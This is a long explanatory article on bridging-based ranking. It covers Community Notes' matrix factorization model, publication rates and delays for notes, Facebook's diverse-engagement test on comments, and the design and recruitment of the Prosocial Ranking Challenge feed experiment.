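To fit the model, the software looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

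total = squared prediction errors + 0.15 × squared intercepts + 0.03 × squared factors

The last two terms penalize extreme values. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, so the model fits the ratings by viewpoint as much as it can before it gives a note a high intercept.

As a simplified example, suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and every rater is at either +1 or −1. Of the raters at +1, 80% call a note helpful, and nobody at −1 has rated it. The model can fit this approval, which is 0.6 above the mean, with the intercept, the factor or both. The penalty is lowest when the factor is five times the intercept, so the factor becomes 0.5 and the intercept only 0.1.

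Now suppose 80% of the raters at −1 also call the note helpful. A factor can't explain this, because it raises the prediction on one side only by lowering it on the other, so the intercept has to rise to about 0.6. The table adds posts A and B from the earlier example, treated as notes, and another note that divides the sides less evenly. Its values are for notes with enough ratings that the penalties make little difference once both sides have voted.

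| Item | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Intercept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated by one side only | 80% | no ratings | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Popular on both sides | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Post A | 90% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 55% | 50% | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| Unanimous on one side, weak on the other | 100% | 30% | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Wojcik and colleagues set the publication threshold at an intercept of 0.40, so only the second and last items would pass. Once both sides have voted, the intercept in this example is the average of their approval rates minus the overall mean. It therefore penalizes low approval from one side less than the minimum or the product does, so posts A and B almost tie, and the last item passes although 70% of one side reject it.

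The result also depends on where zero falls on the axis. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) questions whether the intercept measures quality apart from ideology, because different hidden factors can fit the same ratings. In the worked example, the 800 raters in group 1 could be placed at +0.4 and the 200 in group 2 at −1.6, which keeps the groups the same distance apart but puts the average rater at zero. The predicted ratings stay exactly the same if post A's intercept rises to 0.54 and post B's to 0.34, but post A would then win, by the same margin as in the count of raw likes. The penalties determine which solution the software chooses, but they don't require zero to lie halfway between the groups.

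### From ratings to a published note

In the 2022 version, the software fitted the model twice:

1. It dropped notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10.
2. It fitted the model and gave each remaining note a provisional label.
3. It compared each rater's early ratings with those labels and removed anyone who matched them less than 66% of the time. It also removed raters whose own notes had done badly.
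4. It fitted the model again without those raters and assigned the final labels.

The first step dropped notes with too few ratings, which left 7,088 of the 15,368 notes from the first 45 weeks. The third step removed about half of the remaining raters and ratings. This limits the influence of careless or malicious raters, but it also excludes people who sincerely disagree with the emerging consensus.

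X has kept the bar for publication at 0.40, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026). It places the threshold for "not helpful" at −0.05, while Wojcik and colleagues originally used −0.08. Notes in between stay hidden with the label "needs more ratings". The 0.40 bar is now only one of several checks, and X has changed much of the surrounding system:

- **A limit on slant.** The note factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.
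- **A waiting period.** Since March 2025 at the latest, X has held every note back for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings. If a separate model predicts that the note will later lose its helpful status, the delay can last up to 180 minutes. Matrix factorization still decides the final status.
- **A direct count on each side.** Under a rule in the documentation for Community Notes, a note becomes "not helpful" if its average rating is 0.4 or lower on both sides of the axis and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or lower. At least three people from each side must have rated it. This is group approval in reverse.
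- **Extra models.** X runs separate versions for particular topics and groups of raters, then reconciles the results.
- **A new way to combine ratings.** X began testing what it calls the Gaussian Model in November 2025, after complaints that notes appeared too slowly, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. It has since become part of the working system.

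All of these models place each person on one axis. Wojcik and colleagues chose a single axis because a second one barely improved predictions on their small dataset, and they expected to add more as the data grew. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) tested additional axes on 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million people. A second axis improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, while a third added little. The second axis is largely independent of left and right, and Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

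Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, since their intercepts were low in both the one-axis and two-axis models. But a one-axis model can't distinguish a note that bridges both divides from one that unites left and right but divides people by trust in institutions.

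### Predicting the response from the text

Both methods above need votes, and a new post has none, so a platform may use classifiers or language models instead. One approach measures how a post is written. Perspective API, a Google service for scoring comments, has seven "bridging" attributes: nuance, compassion, personal story, reasoning, curiosity, affinity and respect. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) averages them into one score and compares ranking by that score with ranking by engagement and by diverse approval.

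These scores measure writing style, not approval. A calm, well-argued case for closing the border may score high on reasoning and respect but appeal to only one side, while a joke about airline food may please everyone and score low on both. A feed that ranks by writing style might improve the tone of political argument without finding common ground, which could still be worthwhile if tone is what makes people hostile.

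Another approach is to have a language model predict what each group would think of a post. One ranker that Stray and colleagues tested used a model to rate each political post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find it. A post needed at least 3 for both, which applies the minimum rule to predicted ratings instead of actual votes.

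*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a more elaborate version, with a separate artificial stand-in for each lawmaker. Each stand-in reads a statement and writes a one-sentence verdict. Software turns the sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares it with reference sentences such as "I'm not sure whether I would agree with this", and converts the similarities into a rating from 1 to 5. This gives finer gradations than asking the model for a number directly, but the rating still describes a simulated lawmaker. A model may capture a party's stereotype better than the range of people who vote for it. Checking this requires comparing the model's guesses with real votes from each group.

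### Comparing the three methods

| | Group approval | Matrix factorization | Text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | Votes from every group on every post | Many overlapping votes by the same people | The text alone, plus real votes to check accuracy |
| **Who defines the divide** | Organisers or a clustering algorithm | The strongest pattern in past votes | Whoever chooses the attributes or writes the prompt |
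| **Main way to game it** | Join or imitate the smaller group | Build a false voting history | Write to please the model |

A shortage of data is the biggest obstacle to using votes in a feed. If a group's true approval rate is 50%, a random sample of 20 votes gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Many posts never get 20 votes from each side, and a post about breaking news may be out of date before it does. Matrix factorization can work with fewer votes per post because it uses each rater's whole rating history, which newcomers lack. Meta's Community Notes, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, ignores people's ratings until they have submitted 10. Text prediction avoids the delay, but it depends on software that can process the post's language and format. Ovadya preferred signals based on interactions partly because software often works worst in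 the languages of places where division does the most harm.

A platform that chooses groups in advance, such as Democrats and Republicans, can state that it aims to bridge them, and outsiders can check whether it does. But it must learn or guess each user's party, and it may overlook a divide that matters more. Groups learned from votes adapt to each country or topic, but the strongest divide in the votes may not be the one anyone hoped to reduce; among football fans, it might be a rivalry between clubs.

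Approval by group can be gamed because it gives extra influence to anyone who can enter the smaller group. In the worked example, each additional like from an existing member of group 2 raises that group's rate by half a percentage point, four times the effect of a like in group 1. If 50 fake accounts passed as members of group 2 and all liked post A, its rate there would rise from 10% to 28%, while the total number of likes would rise by less than 7%.

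Matrix factorization makes this harder, since an account has to vote like the other side for some time before its approval counts as support from that side. Blocking a note is easier, because opposition from one side may be enough. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a published note as unhelpful. The note lost its status after about 24 hours. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign was responsible, but the same investigation found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. X looks for groups of accounts that rate together, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), and also compares the scores of notes it is about to publish with ratings from randomly chosen people.

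Honest writers may also game these systems by saying only things that no one could object to. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used four sets of Polis votes to test whether vaguer statements win more support across groups. They did not, and in some of the data they won less. However, people in a consultation have come to discuss a specific question and may be less patient with platitudes than people scrolling through a feed. Text prediction is the most exposed to this kind of writing, because an author with a similar model can revise a post before publishing it until it scores well.

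## What happened when platforms used bridging?

Large platforms have used bridging mainly to order the comments under a post and to decide which fact-checking notes to attach to misleading posts. Thorburn and Ovadya pointed out in *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (Nieman Lab, 2023) that Facebook and X had used bridging, but not in the main feed. Some results for comments and notes are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if a platform ranked a whole feed this way.

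### Facebook's test on comments

Facebook studied bridging for comments in 2020 and added it to comment ranking in 2021. Outsiders learned of this from internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) gives the fullest account of the method, which Facebook called "diverse engagement".

Facebook already had a model called World2Vec, which turns each user's social connections and past activity into a list of numbers. Comparing two users' lists gives a score for how similar they are. Facebook used these scores to check whether the people who had reacted positively to a comment resembled each other, and ranked the comment higher if they didn't. For example, two comments might have 50 likes each, one from a tight circle of friends and the other from people with little in common. A count of likes would rank them equally, but ranking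 by diverse engagement would put the second comment higher.

In Facebook's experiments, the change reduced views of bullying comments and violations of the platform's rules. On political topics, users judged comments with diverse positive engagement to be "healthier" and "good for the community". Facebook also saw gains when it boosted people whose earlier posts dissimilar users had approved of. Thorburn and Ovadya add that comments with this kind of support were "much less likely" to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence. Views of comments also rose by 0.69%, a significant gain by the standards of platform tests.

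These accounts don't say how many users the experiments included, how long the experiments ran or what the margins of error were. It is also uncertain how much political division the system bridged. Cunningham and colleagues quote the 2020 study as finding higher quality in comments that appealed to a "[politically] diverse audience", but they added the word in brackets. World2Vec doesn't directly encode political views, so two people might count as dissimilar because they live in different countries or have different hobbies.

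Facebook judged the change by its existing measures of quality and rule-breaking, and these improved. It didn't ask whether people felt warmer towards their political opponents. The test is therefore good evidence that diverse approval can be used to identify comments that are more civil, but it can't show that reading them reduces affective polarization.

It is unclear whether Facebook still uses diverse engagement as a signal. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* describes a ranking based on several signals, including a comment's relevance to the post and its popularity among all viewers. Diverse engagement could be another, but the document does not confirm this.

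### How many notes reach the public

Community Notes has a much longer public record, because X publishes its code and data. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* reports that Twitter's researchers compared eight ways of ranking notes while developing the system. They used surveys to measure how much readers agreed with the misleading tweets and how much they trusted the notes. Wojcik and colleagues found that the bridging method was better than a non-bridging baseline at choosing notes that people of different political affiliations considered helpful.

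Because the system is so selective, most notes are never published. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites an estimate that about 11.5% of proposed notes are published. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reviews the system's first four years and gives a figure for posts instead of notes. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
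|---|---|
| Proposed notes that X published | about 11.5% |
| Posts with at least one proposed note that ended up with a published one | 9% |
| Health notes that received a verdict of either "helpful" or "not helpful" | 12.1% |

Some unpublished notes should stay hidden because they are wrong, badly sourced or attached to posts that need no correction. But a note can also stay hidden because too few people rated it, or because its raters disagreed along their usual lines. The publication rate doesn't separate these cases, so we can't use it to estimate how many good notes go unpublished.

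The most active 10% of contributors write about 58% of notes, according to research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. X has tried to direct their effort by letting ordinary users request a note on a post. *Request a Note* (2025) found that 53.6% of requested posts received one, but estimated that requests prompted only 12.1% of those notes. When a request did prompt a prolific contributor to write, raters found the notes more helpful and less polarizing than other notes, though this may be because those contributors picked the most misleading posts.

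### How quickly notes appear

In the health sample, the median time from a post to its first proposed note was 10.4 hours, and a verdict took another 7.2 hours. At these median times, a misleading post published at 9 a.m. would get its first note at 7:24 p.m. and a verdict at 2:36 a.m. the next day. By then, many of its eventual viewers would have seen it. These figures come from before X began testing the Gaussian Model.

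*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.4% of misleading posts had received a fact-checking reply from another user before anyone created a note. Posts that later displayed a note had a median of 15.5 such replies by the time a first note typically appeared. So most of the delay in displaying a note comes after somebody has noticed the error. Notes add prominence and a check by people with different views, but both come late. A platform could shorten the wait by helping contributors turn good replies into notes, but it would still have to collect the ratings.

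### What notes do to the spread of a post

A published note seems to slow a post's spread. During the Birdwatch pilot, Twitter's internal tests found that people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the misleading tweet. Later research covered by the four-year review found that once a post had a note, its reposts fell by nearly 50% and its replies and quotes by more than 30%. Posts also get less engagement as they age, so the later estimates depend on how well researchers accounted for that. Still, both the internal tests and the later research found that notes reduced engagement.

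A 50% fall after the note appears is much smaller when measured over the life of the post. Take a post that would have had 10,000 reposts without a note:

| Reposts before the note | Reposts still to come without a note | Reposts prevented | Share of the total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The effect across the platform is even smaller because most posts never get a note. If 9 of every 100 posts with a proposed note end up showing one, and each note arrives after 80% of the reposts, the system prevents about 0.9% of all reposts in that group. This assumes the posts are equally popular, and the figure would be higher if notes reached the most popular ones. A note can therefore work well on a single post while the programme does little about misinformation as a whole. Publishing more notes, or publishing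 them earlier, would help more than making each note slightly more persuasive.

Notes might also work by discouraging people who post misleading claims, but the evidence is mixed. The four-year review cites studies in which users posted less often and wrote more thoughtfully after receiving notes. A larger study published in August 2026, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, found that users who had been publicly corrected did not go on to post detectably fewer misleading claims. It compared 29,049 misleading posts that displayed a note with 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, matching them on topic, sentiment and timing, and on the user's verified status, follower count and account age.

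That comparison is more informative than tracking people before and after a note, since both groups had written something that a contributor wanted to correct. But the sample includes only posts that were still online when researchers collected the data. It therefore leaves out anyone who deleted a post out of embarrassment after receiving a note, and notes may influence those people most.

### Notes on the most contested subjects

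Bridging should work least well where people disagree most. The algorithm can discount contributors' partisanship, but it can't publish a note that one side refuses to support. Earlier research cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that contributors are more likely to write negative notes on posts by political opponents and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful.

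This meant that users missed some corrections during the 2024 US election campaign. The four-year review cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which reported that X never showed users some of the notes about the presidential election. The request feature does little to help because it leads contributors to focus on highly misleading posts and give less priority to political ones.

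At most 12.1% of the health notes could have been published, which is close to the 11.5% estimated for notes in general, so health notes as a whole don't appear to do unusually badly. But Andreou and Sirivianos found that X seldom publishes notes that divide people by their trust in institutions, even when left and right broadly agree about them. Averages for a broad subject such as health can hide this, because they mix notes about vaccines with notes about miracle diets.

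The notes that X publishes seem fairly reliable. Research on Covid-19 vaccines, also cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that notes on misleading posts were typically of good quality. X's system therefore errs mostly by failing to show a note. That is a sensible choice for a company that wants people of all parties to trust its labels, but many false claims about elections and public health go uncorrected.

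### Which other platforms have adopted notes

YouTube announced a feature in 2024 that lets users add notes to videos. The company describes its method as a bridging-based algorithm but had not published it when *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* came out. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) reported that Meta ended its partnership with outside fact-checkers in the United States in January 2025 and turned to notes instead. Meta modelled its programme on X's. In 2025 TikTok announced a test of a similar feature, Footnotes (cited in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, 2026).

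By late 2026 the method had spread well beyond X, but nearly all the detailed evidence still comes from X. The figures above may not apply to other platforms, because a video takes longer to check than a short post and contributors on Facebook may differ from those on X. A low publication rate may matter little where notes supplement professional fact-checking, but Meta replaced professional fact-checking with notes in the United States.

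### From notes to ordinary posts

Ranking a feed is a different problem from choosing notes. Contributors rate notes only for helpfulness, but people like the jokes, family news and political arguments in a feed for many reasons. When a note fails to win support from both sides, the post it was written for keeps its place in the feed. If posts had to pass the same test, a platform would push most political argument down the feed.

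Facebook has used a simple bridging signal to rank news. It surveyed users about the credibility of news sites and treated a site as trustworthy only if it had wide support. Because this signal scores publishers rather than individual posts, a bitter column and a conciliatory one from the same newspaper get the same credit.

In a better-documented change that didn't involve bridging, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political content. According to *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, angry reactions to that content fell by more than 50%, and bullying and inaccurate information also declined. A platform can evidently make political content less hostile without measuring diverse approval. Anyone proposing a bridging feed should therefore compare it with this simpler change as well as with the ordinary feed.

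In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues analysed 70 million web links shared on Facebook to see how bridging might affect news in a feed. A simple version of bridging raised the quality of the sources at the top, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. This is because a story about a rescued dog that 70% of each party likes will rank above an excellent article on abortion that 45% of each party likes. The researchers suggest that a platform ranking many topics together may need to take the topic into account. It could, for instance, compare articles on abortion only with each other, then decide separately how much space the subject deserves. Because the study analysed existing data, it doesn't show how users would respond to a feed that used bridging.

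X has come closest to trying diverse approval on ordinary posts. In June 2025 it began a pilot with a very small number of Community Notes contributors in the United States, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). The pilot worked as follows:

1. X used contributors' past ratings to find people with a range of viewpoints.
2. When a post's early likes met certain conditions, some of these contributors saw a prompt on it in their feeds.
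3. They rated the post and gave reasons, such as that it was funny or helped to unify people on a polarizing subject.
4. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm that identifies posts liked by people with different perspectives.

Because X already knew how its contributors tended to vote, a few of their ratings could partly make up for the shortage of votes on new posts. But people who volunteer to check facts may not share the tastes of other users. X also prompted contributors to rate a post only after it received early likes, so a good post that nobody had noticed would never reach them.

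The ratings didn't affect how many people saw a post. Social Media Today reported that X told users the ratings might later help to "spotlight" posts liked by people who normally disagree. The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts* quotes a 24 July 2025 update in which X announced a further step starting that day. It is unclear whether X has since extended, changed or dropped the pilot.

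## How did the Prosocial Ranking Challenge test new feeds on real users?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, whereas X's pilot had collected ratings without changing feeds. Participants installed the software in their own browsers, so the project didn't need the platforms' permission. Stray led the project with researchers and engineers from Berkeley, three other universities and the Civic Health Project, a non-profit that works on political polarization. They found most of the algorithms through a public contest.

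### The contest

On 18 January 2024 Stray and colleagues offered $60,000 in prizes for new rankers, which are programs that take a set of posts and reorder them, remove some or add others. Up to ten finalists would each get $1,000 and a month to turn a prototype into software fit for real users. Finalists who met the technical requirements would share another $50,000, and the organisers would test up to five of their rankers.

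A panel of academics judged entries on scientific merit, desirability and technical quality. For scientific merit, a team needed a plausible theory of how different posts would change people's knowledge, well-being or attitudes in a conflict, and some reason to expect an effect large enough to detect. Desirability meant that the change would improve on current feeds.

Shortly before the April deadline, the organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge advised entrants to aim for the largest change that wouldn't make people stop using a platform. A small change would probably have no measurable effect, but an irritating one would drive participants away, and if one group lost more people than another, the groups would no longer be comparable. Every ranker also had to work on all three platforms. Most survey questions would be about attitudes in general, so a ranker that did little on Reddit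 would have a weaker overall effect on anyone who used Reddit.

The organisers received 21 entries, and the judges picked eight finalists. The five finalists that lost took varied approaches, according to descriptions published by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Jana Lasser's ranker would have displayed a warning against further scrolling when it ran out of good posts. Killian McLoughlin's team planned to push down posts that expressed moral outrage or had few likes per retweet, while Alex Moehring focused on links to low-credibility news sites.

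The other two were closer to the bridging methods already described. According to the QUT GenAI Lab's *GenAI Lab team makes the finals of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, one team had a language model play people with different political views and rank the feed as each would. The team then merged the rankings to balance the opinions in the feed. CNetS, a research group at Indiana University, scored posts by the emotions they provoked and the political variety of the people who reacted to them.

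The number of rankers in the trial depended on how many participants the organisers could recruit, and they settled on three winners:

- *Add News* inserts posts from reliable news outlets.
- *Diverse Approval* replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value. Its team included Thorburn, Ovadya and Milli.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces political posts with ones that defy expectations about either side.

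The organisers added two rankers built on Google's Perspective API. *Uprank Bridging* ranks posts with constructive attributes, such as curiosity, higher in the feed. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* does the same and also ranks posts with hostile attributes lower.

One judge, Magdalena Wojcieszak of the University of California, Davis, belonged to the team behind *Add News*. To guard against such conflicts, the contest rules required anonymous entries and excluded judges from decisions in which they had an interest. Lack of time was a more practical weakness. The challenge's organisers acknowledge in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the rankers never had a real cycle of user testing, so the trial was the first serious test of whether people liked them.

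### The funders

In an appeal for donations, *Large-scale RCT testing of AI effects on 2024 election*, Stray estimated that testing one more ranker would cost about $60,000. Recruiting 1,500 people at $20 each and paying each of them $15 for surveys would cost $52,500, and most of the rest would go to servers. The appeal raised nothing, but the DALHAP Foundation, Project Liberty and Google Jigsaw had already given a total of about $600,000. Other funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Reset.Tech and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, the project had cost almost $1 million by late 2024, including more than $400,000 for software.

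Jigsaw, the part of Google that makes Perspective API, helped pay for the trial. Two of the five rankers used Jigsaw's classifiers, and the people who implemented those classifiers co-authored the results. Neither of these rankers had been among the eight finalists. The organisers say that all the funding came without conditions, and they used the same statistical methods for every ranker. The connection is still relevant when comparing the Jigsaw rankers with the contest winners.

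### How the extension changed a feed

The team built an extension for Google's Chrome browser. It intercepted the data passing between the platform and the page, in four steps:

1. When a participant opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension asked the platform for the first batch of posts. On X and Reddit a batch was 50 posts.
2. It sent the posts' text to the team's server, where the ranker assigned to that participant reordered them, removed some or added others.
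3. The server returned the new list half a second after receiving the old one.
4. The page displayed the new list in the platform's usual design.

Facebook supplies only five posts at a time, and collecting 50 before showing any would have taken too long. The extension instead fetched 10, then another 35 in the background.

Advertisements stayed where the platform had put them, as did pictures and videos without text. Suppose a feed contains post A, an advertisement, post B, a video without text, post C and post D, and the ranker orders the posts D, C, B, A. The participant sees D, the advertisement, C, the video, B and A.

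The platform's own algorithm still ran first, so a ranker that only reordered posts couldn't promote a thoughtful post unless the platform had already selected it. For this reason, the organisers told entrants that adding posts, which earlier research extensions of this kind couldn't do, might be the most powerful strategy. Rankers also couldn't move posts between batches, so people who scrolled past the first batch saw the platform's usual order from there on. The extension had no effect on phones, where people do most of their social media browsing.

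Participants had agreed to share their data, but the friends whose posts appeared in their feeds had not. To protect both groups, the organisers ran each ranker in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Background Processes*. A separate program could collect public posts from the internet and add them to the ranker's database, but it couldn't read anything there. The ranker couldn't send this program a list of people whose posts it should collect, because the names might have revealed who was taking part. Two of the winning teams did use OpenAI's models, but to assess public posts they had collected in advance. A research ethics committee at Berkeley approved the study in May 2024.

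### Why every feed waited half a second

Each ranker had to process a batch within 500 milliseconds at least 95% of the time. The original announcement had set the limit at 100 milliseconds. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, 500 milliseconds was enough to run about 300 posts through a language model with 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

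The control group saw posts in the platform's original order, but their posts went through the same server, where a program waited 500 milliseconds and returned the list unchanged. Without this delay, the groups would have differed in speed as well as content. If people with new feeds had then spent less time on Facebook, researchers couldn't have told whether the posts or the slower loading was the reason.

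The full delay was one to two seconds on most platforms, because the extension also had to fetch the posts before sending them. The team gradually raised the delay from zero to 1,200 milliseconds over each person's first two weeks, because a sudden slowdown might have prompted people to remove the extension. The trial compares new feeds with slightly slowed versions of the ordinary ones, and both groups may have used the platforms less than they would have without the extension.

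### Finding participants

In the funding appeal, Stray had listed four ways the project might fail: expensive recruitment, late software, retaliation by the platforms and heavy dropout. Recruitment soon proved expensive. The project had budgeted $20 per installation, based on a 2022 study that had recruited through Facebook ads, but in the 2024 election season ads cost $50 to $90 per installation.

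The team instead recruited through more than a dozen market research firms, which invited people to take a short screening survey. To qualify, people had to be using Chrome on a computer, use at least one of the three platforms, and do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. In the survey, the team explained that it would collect data and make small changes to what people saw. It offered $5 for each of two later surveys, plus a chance to win $500 for keeping the extension for five months.

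| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| People who started the screening survey | 255,449 |
| People who passed it | 90,700 |
| People who installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Installers who completed the baseline survey | 16,823 |
| People who also kept the extension for at least a week | 9,386 |
| People who still had it on 10 January 2025 | 5,294 |
| Responses to the midline survey | 5,700 |
| Responses to the final survey | 3,739 |

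The first two rows leave out people recruited through ads or through two firms that did their own screening. The researchers analysed data from the 9,386 people in the fifth row. About 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic, 65% were white and 47% were men.

Many people who passed the screening lost interest before installing the extension, and about 44% of those who completed the baseline survey removed it within a week. The team suspects the payment terms were partly to blame, since participants often emailed to ask when they would be paid. In hindsight, the researchers would have explained the payments more clearly and sent monthly reminders.

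Recruitment cost more than $400,000, and over 80% of that went to finding people rather than paying them for surveys. More money wouldn't have made it much faster, because the team needed so many people so quickly that, by its own account, it essentially saturated the consumer research industry for a few weeks.

For the midline survey, the organisers sent reminders by email and browser notification, and doubled the $5 reward for people who hadn't answered by 3 November. But because of a bug, only a third of participants received the emails until the morning of 4 November, one day before the survey closed. By the organisers' count, about 77% of the roughly 6,500 people who had used the extension since the start of October still responded.

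Only 53% of the analysed sample, or about 5,000 people, completed either the midline or the final survey, yet the midline survey alone drew 5,700 responses, presumably including some from people outside the sample. Completion rates for people with new feeds and people in the control group differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Who received which feed, and when

The extension used a random number generator to assign each new participant to a group. Each of the five experimental groups, known as arms, received one-seventh of participants, and the control group received two-sevenths. For a sample of 9,386, that is about 1,340 people per arm and 2,680 in the control group. Doubling the control group is efficient because each extra member makes all five comparisons with it more precise.

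The organisers had planned for about 1,500 people per arm, which they calculated would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. Ranking changes typically move polarization by less than half that amount, according to Cunningham's workshop, so a single arm could easily miss a real effect. The main analysis pools all five arms and compares them with the control group. This makes a small effect easier to detect but can't show which ranker caused it.

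Participants kept their ordinary feed for at least 14 days after joining so the researchers could record their normal behavior. An earlier plan was to start the new feeds in July and run them for four months before the election. Slow recruitment and unfinished software delayed the schedule by two months, and even then the arms didn't all start at the same time.

| Arm | Start on X and Reddit | Start on Facebook | Days before midline survey | Days before final survey |
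|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | 6 September | 6 September | 53 | 126 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | 6 September | 6 September | 53 | 126 |
| *Add News* | 5 October | 21 October | 24 (Facebook: 8) | 97 (Facebook: 81) |
| *Diverse Approval* | 5 October | 21 October | 24 (Facebook: 8) | 97 (Facebook: 81) |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | 6 October | 21 October | 23 (Facebook: 8) | 96 (Facebook: 81) |

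The last two columns count the days until each survey opened. The midline survey ran from 29 October to 5 November 2024, which was election day. The organisers wanted answers before the result because they thought the election might change attitudes enough to hide any earlier effect of the feeds. The final survey ran from 10 to 20 January 2025, and the team began removing the extension automatically in February.

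### What the researchers promised to measure

On 29 August 2024, eight days before the first new feeds went live, the team registered its plan with the American Economic Association. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, listed ten primary outcomes:

| Outcome | How the team planned to measure it |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | Feeling thermometers for both parties, and comfort with having friends in each |
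| Intergroup empathy | Whether people find it hard, and think it important, to see the other party's point of view |
| Support for partisan violence | Whether threats and violence by one's own side are ever justified |
| Perceptions of opponents | How the average opponent would answer questions about violence |
| Political knowledge | Telling real headlines from altered ones |
| Mental health | Five questions about mood, energy and interest in life |
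| Meaningful connection | Recent connections with others, and negative experiences, on each platform |
| Experiences on platforms | Learning something useful, or seeing content "bad for the world", on each platform |
| Negative emotions | Whether reading the feed causes anger, sadness or disgust |
| Social media use | Active time and engagement rate |

Social trust, or how far people think that others can be trusted, was a secondary outcome.

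The knowledge test used five recent political headlines, two or three of which the team had altered. In one false headline, a federal court had ruled that Google was not an illegal monopoly. The question about negative emotions appeared only in a short survey that the extension inserted into the feed about once a week.

Active time is the number of minutes a day that a platform is the page in use on a participant's computer. The extension checked this every minute and also recorded what people saw and did. By the end, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had data on 196 million feed items and 84 million reactions such as likes and shares.

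### Where the analysis departed from the plan

Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever measure gives an exciting result. It works best when the plan is precise, but this plan was vague about its most important outcome. Beknazar-Yuzbashev wrote that the team would standardize the four answers about polarization and add them up. Taken literally, this would add warmth towards one party to warmth towards the other, so a person who liked everyone would seem the most polarized. The team instead subtracted the answers about the other party from those about the participant's own party, then averaged the thermometer and friendship results. This is the usual way to measure affective polarization and surely what the researchers had meant.

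Some other changes affect how to read the results:

- **Engagement rate.** The plan was to divide the number of reactions by the number of posts seen. A software fault spoiled the count of posts seen on Facebook before September, so the team reported the total number of reactions instead.
- **Experiences on social media.** The team merged meaningful connection and experiences on platforms into one measure, because both sets of questions came from the Neely index, an existing survey of good and bad experiences on social media.
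- **Social trust.** The plan had included a question about friendship with the other party by mistake. The team reported results both with and without it.
- **Sample.** More people completed the baseline survey than the planned 15,000, but the researchers analysed only those who kept the extension for at least a week. They repeated the main analysis with minimum stays of two days and two weeks. The plan had allowed for at most 12,000 people to remain until the final survey, and fewer than a third of that number answered it.
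- **Rankers.** The team dropped several classifiers from the two Jigsaw arms. The one for nuance, for instance, had turned out mostly to measure the length of a comment.

The researchers also postponed their planned analyses of how much political and toxic content people saw. These analyses would help explain how each ranker worked by showing what changed in participants' feeds.

The original registration covered only two of the five arms. The researchers say they submitted an amendment for the other three before those arms began on 5 and 6 October. The registry's public page doesn't confirm this, because the latest changes were published there on 22 October. The team may have submitted the amendment earlier, and the midline survey was still a week away on 22 October.

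### Comparing changes instead of levels

People's feelings about the two parties were likely to shift around a presidential election whatever their feeds contained. The researchers separated that shift from the effect of the new feeds with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Here is an example with invented figures for the thermometer gap:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
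|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| New feed | 52 | 54 | +2 |

The effect is the change in the group with the new feed minus the change in the control group:

(54 − 52) − (54 − 50) = −2

The new feed made the gap 2 degrees smaller than it would otherwise have been. Someone who looked only at the final answers would conclude that the feed did nothing, because the figure was 54 in both groups. The gap widened by 2 degrees among people with the new feed, so anyone who followed only that group would conclude that the feed did harm.

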